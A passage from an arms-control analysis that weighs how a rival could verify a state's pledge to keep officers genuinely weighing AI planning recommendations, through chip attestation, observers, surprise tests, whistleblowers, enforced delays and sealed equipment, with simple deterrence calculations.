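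In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that records, routine inspections and national intelligence would together make violations too risky for any state. Their argument partly depends on intelligence agencies noticing any prohibited activity large enough to matter strategically. It is reasonable to expect agencies to notice a new fleet of armed drones, which an army has to build and test, but officers can stop reading recommendations without building anything. Altmann himself says researchers still need to study systematically how a state might cheat.

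### Certificates from the machines

A could prove what its computers do instead of recording what officers do. Attestation is a signed statement from a computer about the program it is running. It relies on security features inside the chip, which hold a secret key that the owner cannot read or change.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list attestation as one of six "layers" of verification. Each layer is meant to detect violations of an AI agreement without the others, so a cheating party would have to defeat all six. The last column applies the layers to a military headquarters, which they were not designed for.

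| Layer | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues | What it might reveal about a headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing | Which version of the planning software gave a recommendation |
| Taps on data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Undeclared work on a declared computer |
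| Sensors for power use and similar signs | Unsolved technical problems | Undeclared work, if there is a lot of it |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to use, but of uncertain effect | Whether officers read what they approve |
| Interviews with staff | Simple and familiar, but people may lie | The same |
| National intelligence | Already in use, but hard for third parties to check | Whatever B's spies can find |

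According to the paper, a state could probably get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. It cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in such security technologies from Intel and AMD. Replacing four million AI chips because of such flaws would cost about $120 billion.

Even perfect chips would leave most of the pledge unverified. The technical layers can verify a rule only if someone can state it as a measurable property of AI models, data or code. A rule that the model must withhold its ranking until an officer has entered a choice meets this condition, but a rule that the officer must weigh the advice does not, because it describes what a person does.

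A could still use a certificate to prove a positive claim, such as that the recommendation in the warehouse case came from the declared software with its safeguards switched on. This is easier to check because it does not require a search for hidden computers. But the pledge also requires A to prove that no other system settled the decision, and such a system could be small. Baker and colleagues confine their scheme to activities that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. A headquarters could use far fewer to run a planning model that somebody else had trained. They calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards, which anyone can buy, match the computing power of 33 Nvidia H100 chips. To rule out a hidden planning system of that size, inspectors would have to establish that nobody in A's armed forces had assembled 100 such cards.

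As a partial exception, they think chip features or data taps might confine a particular model to monitored machines by encrypting it so that no other machine could run it. But A's officers could download a different model for free and ask it the same questions.

A cheat will choose the route least likely to expose it, so the weakest check roughly determines the chance of detection. Suppose inspectors would catch 90 percent of lies about declared computers but only 5 percent of hidden systems. An opportunist would use a hidden system, so q would be about 0.05. If the rate of false findings were only 1 percent, the ratio of q to that rate would be 5, which is enough in principle. But the penalty would have to be 250, or 25 times what the opportunist gains, and it is hard to think of one that large.

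In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) estimate that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computations today, but that states could do so after five years of serious effort. This estimate already assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI in data centres for secret work. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, they rate the prospects of verification as "very limited" now and still only "limited" after five years.

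Command software could fall under either estimate. A planning model for a national headquarters may run in a data centre. A field headquarters has to keep working when the enemy cuts its links, so it will probably carry its own computers, which would be almost as hard to inspect as a weapon.

Harack and colleagues propose testing software in a data centre in a neutral country. Both sides would guard it, and nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both. Either might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the machines if someone attacked the building. A could send a copy of its planning software there, B's tests could run on it, and only "pass" or "fail" would come out. B would learn whether the software had the promised safeguards, but nothing about A's war plans. The proposal depends on solving security problems that have no publicly known robust solution. The tests would also show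 only what the copy does, so B would need certificates from the chips at A's headquarters to know that officers there used the same version.

### People who could tell

Routine approval happens in front of colleagues, so people are better placed than machines to notice it.

Inviting foreign observers to exercises is the least intrusive option. Altmann suggests that an agreement on autonomous weapons should oblige states to accept them, as European states have done for conventional forces. Under the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building rules, a state must invite observers to most exercises with 13,000 troops or more. B's officers would watch A's staff fight an imaginary war, so A's real plans would stay hidden. But states may underreport their troops to stay below the threshold. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise, and NATO governments believed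 the true number was much higher.

To test for routine approval, the organizers of an exercise could plant a few recommendations that an attentive officer ought to reject, such as a strike on a bridge that A's own troops are about to cross. Suppose they plant five, and a careful officer has an 80 percent chance of catching each. The chance that such an officer misses four or more is less than 1 percent, while an officer who never reads the recommendations misses all five. The test can therefore distinguish careful officers from careless ones even when good software makes their ordinary records look alike. However, officers who know that foreigners are watching will read everything that day, so the results may not reflect how they usually work.

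The test would be more informative if officers took it without warning, during ordinary work. Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage and telling the screener afterwards. In a headquarters, the software could occasionally insert a false recommendation and cancel it as soon as someone approved it. The risks are greater than at an airport, because a failure to cancel the recommendation could kill people, and an officer who suspected a test might hesitate over a real warning. An opportunist could also tell its officers which recommendations were false.

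Surprise tests would therefore most help a government that sincerely wants to stop its staff from sliding into routine approval, and this can matter to B. In the opening example, B's doubts about A's motives and A's staff together put the chance of failure at 36 percent, just above B's limit. If B believed that surprise tests cut the chance of a slide from 20 percent to 5, the total would fall to 24 percent and B would hold back, even though it had learned nothing new about A's motives.

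B would need a reason to trust the tests. An independent auditor might provide one while revealing less than the observers whom an honest A turned away earlier. Suppose the auditor proves 40 percent of breaches and wrongly condemns 4 percent of honest states. It reports only "pass" or "fail", so A loses 1 through leaks instead of 5. A penalty of 28 would then deter an opportunist. An honest A would expect to lose about 2.1 in total, with 1.1 from false findings and 1 from leaks. It would let the auditor in because it loses 4 if B distrusts it.

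The result depends on B trusting someone else's "pass". Harack and colleagues expect inspecting states to want direct inspection, because it gives them more reliable information, and inspected states to prefer an intermediary that can protect their secrets. Either side might also bribe or spy on an auditor from a neutral country.

A's own parliament could send inspectors. Germany's parliament has a commissioner for the armed forces who can visit any unit without notice and demand files. Any soldier can write to the commissioner without going through a superior. The commissioner publishes an annual report that foreign governments can read. If such an official reported that targeting officers had stopped reading the software's reasons, B would have good evidence from a source with no motive to help it. B would learn much less from a report that did not mention the subject, because the commissioner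 might not have asked, or might have put the answer in a classified annex. Legislators may also share the government's wish to win.

Whistleblowers need more protection, because a government can punish them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the state under inspection should regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same length of time so nobody could tell who had talked, and both sides would agree on the questions in advance to protect unrelated secrets. The scheme could also offer rewards or asylum. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined government might confine a violation to a few loyal people. An opportunist would struggle to confine routine approval in this way, since everyone on the shift takes part. However, officers who had never worked any other way might see nothing to report.

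A programme that takes reports from many people also receives more false ones. Suppose each officer has a 2 percent chance of reporting a real breach and a 0.2 percent chance of making a false allegation against an honest state. The figures below show how often such reports would lead to a finding of breach.

| Officers interviewed | Reports needed for a finding | Real breaches established | Honest states condemned | Ratio |
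|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 55% | 7.7% | 7.2 |
| 300 | 1 | 99.8% | 45% | 2.2 |
| 300 | 3 | 94% | 2.3% | 41 |

If a single report is enough for a finding, interviewing 300 officers is worse than interviewing 40. If the panel requires three reports, the larger programme looks excellent, but that result is too favourable because the calculation assumes that officers decide independently what to report. A popular commander could keep a whole headquarters silent, and B's intelligence service could pay three officers to lie. Baker and colleagues would pay rewards only for allegations that investigators can confirm independently, but here investigators might have no evidence except the approval logs.

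Interviews also become harder to arrange in wartime, when the pledge matters most. No army will readily send its targeting officers to a foreign-run office during a campaign. The programme could question them after they rotated home, but it would then learn about a breach some months late.

### Slowness that a rival can see

A could also give up some of the speed that makes machine command attractive, for example by promising that no order for a new offensive operation will take effect until six hours after the staff proposes it. B cannot see the proposal, but it can time how quickly A reacts to events on the battlefield. Altmann lists a suspiciously fast reaction among the signs that an army may be using autonomous weapons. B can look for this sign without access to A's headquarters, so A does not have to reveal its secrets.

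Response time is imperfect evidence of human judgment. If A prepared a plan weeks earlier, it could respond quickly without breaking its pledge. A slow response doesn't prove that a person made the decision either, because software can choose a plan in a second and then wait six hours.

The delay does reduce the temptation to cheat, as a joint limit on speed would. Suppose an opportunist gains 10 by deferring to AI, 6 from speed and 4 from better choices. If the delay removes the gain from speed, investigators need to be only twice as likely to condemn a cheat as an honest state, instead of 3.5 times as likely. With q at 0.12 and f at 0.05, no penalty would work without the delay, but with it a penalty of 57 deters the opportunist, and an honest A expects to lose about 2.9 through false findings.

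An honest A would therefore sign only if being slow reduced its payoff by less than about 1.1, and the loss may well be larger. If each army finds a gap in the other's lines, a six-hour wait hurts whichever army is bound by it. A mutual delay would do much less harm than a unilateral one. Any workable rule would also have to exempt defence. Gubrud and Altmann would let a system that intercepts incoming missiles fire automatically, but have it wait for a human for as long as safety allows. Applied to a headquarters, the same principle would let A respond at once to an attack, which gives its lawyers a reason to describe most operations as responses.

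States sometimes give up some military advantage to reassure others. Patell and Guest point out that during the Cold War the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

Physically separating the planning computer from the network that carries orders would slow A down, because an officer would have to retype each order or read it over the radio. This prevents open delegation and makes it likely that someone at least reads the order. A neutral inspector could check the wiring without seeing any plans. But the officer could still transmit every recommendation unchanged, and retyping would introduce some errors.

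A could also keep the equipment that would connect its planning software to its weapons in a sealed store. The best-known example of keeping a system's parts separate comes from nuclear forces. China promised in 1964 that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and most outside experts believe that for decades it stored most of its warheads away from the missiles that would carry them. Before a surprise attack, convoys would have had to take warheads to the missile brigades, and American intelligence would have had some chance of noticing. The practice therefore gave China's promise support that Brezhnev's lacked.

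China's practice of storing warheads away from its missiles has been changing. In 2021 researchers studying satellite images found about 300 new missile silos in three fields in northern and western China. The US Defense Department says that China is preparing part of its force to launch on warning of an attack, before enemy missiles land, which it could not do with the warheads stored far away. In 2024 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China might be keeping warheads on missiles in peacetime for the first time, about 24 of them. The Defense Department reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the new silos. However, those missiles may not carry warheads, and satellite images cannot show whether they do.

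Experts disagree about what the separate storage proved. It fits a sincere policy of striking second, since a country that plans only to retaliate can wait, but it fits equally well with a leadership that feared accidents or did not fully trust its officers with nuclear weapons. The recent changes are just as ambiguous. Ready missiles would suit a government that had abandoned its pledge, but a government that still expects to strike second may also want them because it fears losing its missiles to an American first strike. China could end separate storage without breaking its pledge, because it never promised to keep the warheads apart from the missiles.

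A's sealed store would need clearer terms that require A to declare its contents and inspectors to check the seals. Even then, A could secretly make a second set of equipment, and routine approval requires no special equipment. B would get warning of only one kind of breach, an open switch to automatic command.

The value of the warning depends on how long A needs to reverse the measure and how long B needs to respond. If A's engineers needed two weeks to reinstall the equipment and B could adopt AI command in one, B would lose 4 instead of 12. If A could reinstall it overnight, B would learn of the change from the seals only after it was complete. Reversal is fastest when the restraint exists only in software. In January 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other. Neither could inspect the other's targeting computers, and either could have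 restored the old targets within minutes. A six-hour delay programmed into a planning system would be no harder to remove.

Making the reversal slow and visible also creates a danger. In a crisis, A might send for the stored equipment because it feared that B was about to attack. B would see the broken seals without knowing why A had opened the store, and for two weeks attacking would look safer than waiting. Frequent practice in peacetime would make an opened store less alarming, but it would also train A's crews to reconnect the equipment faster.
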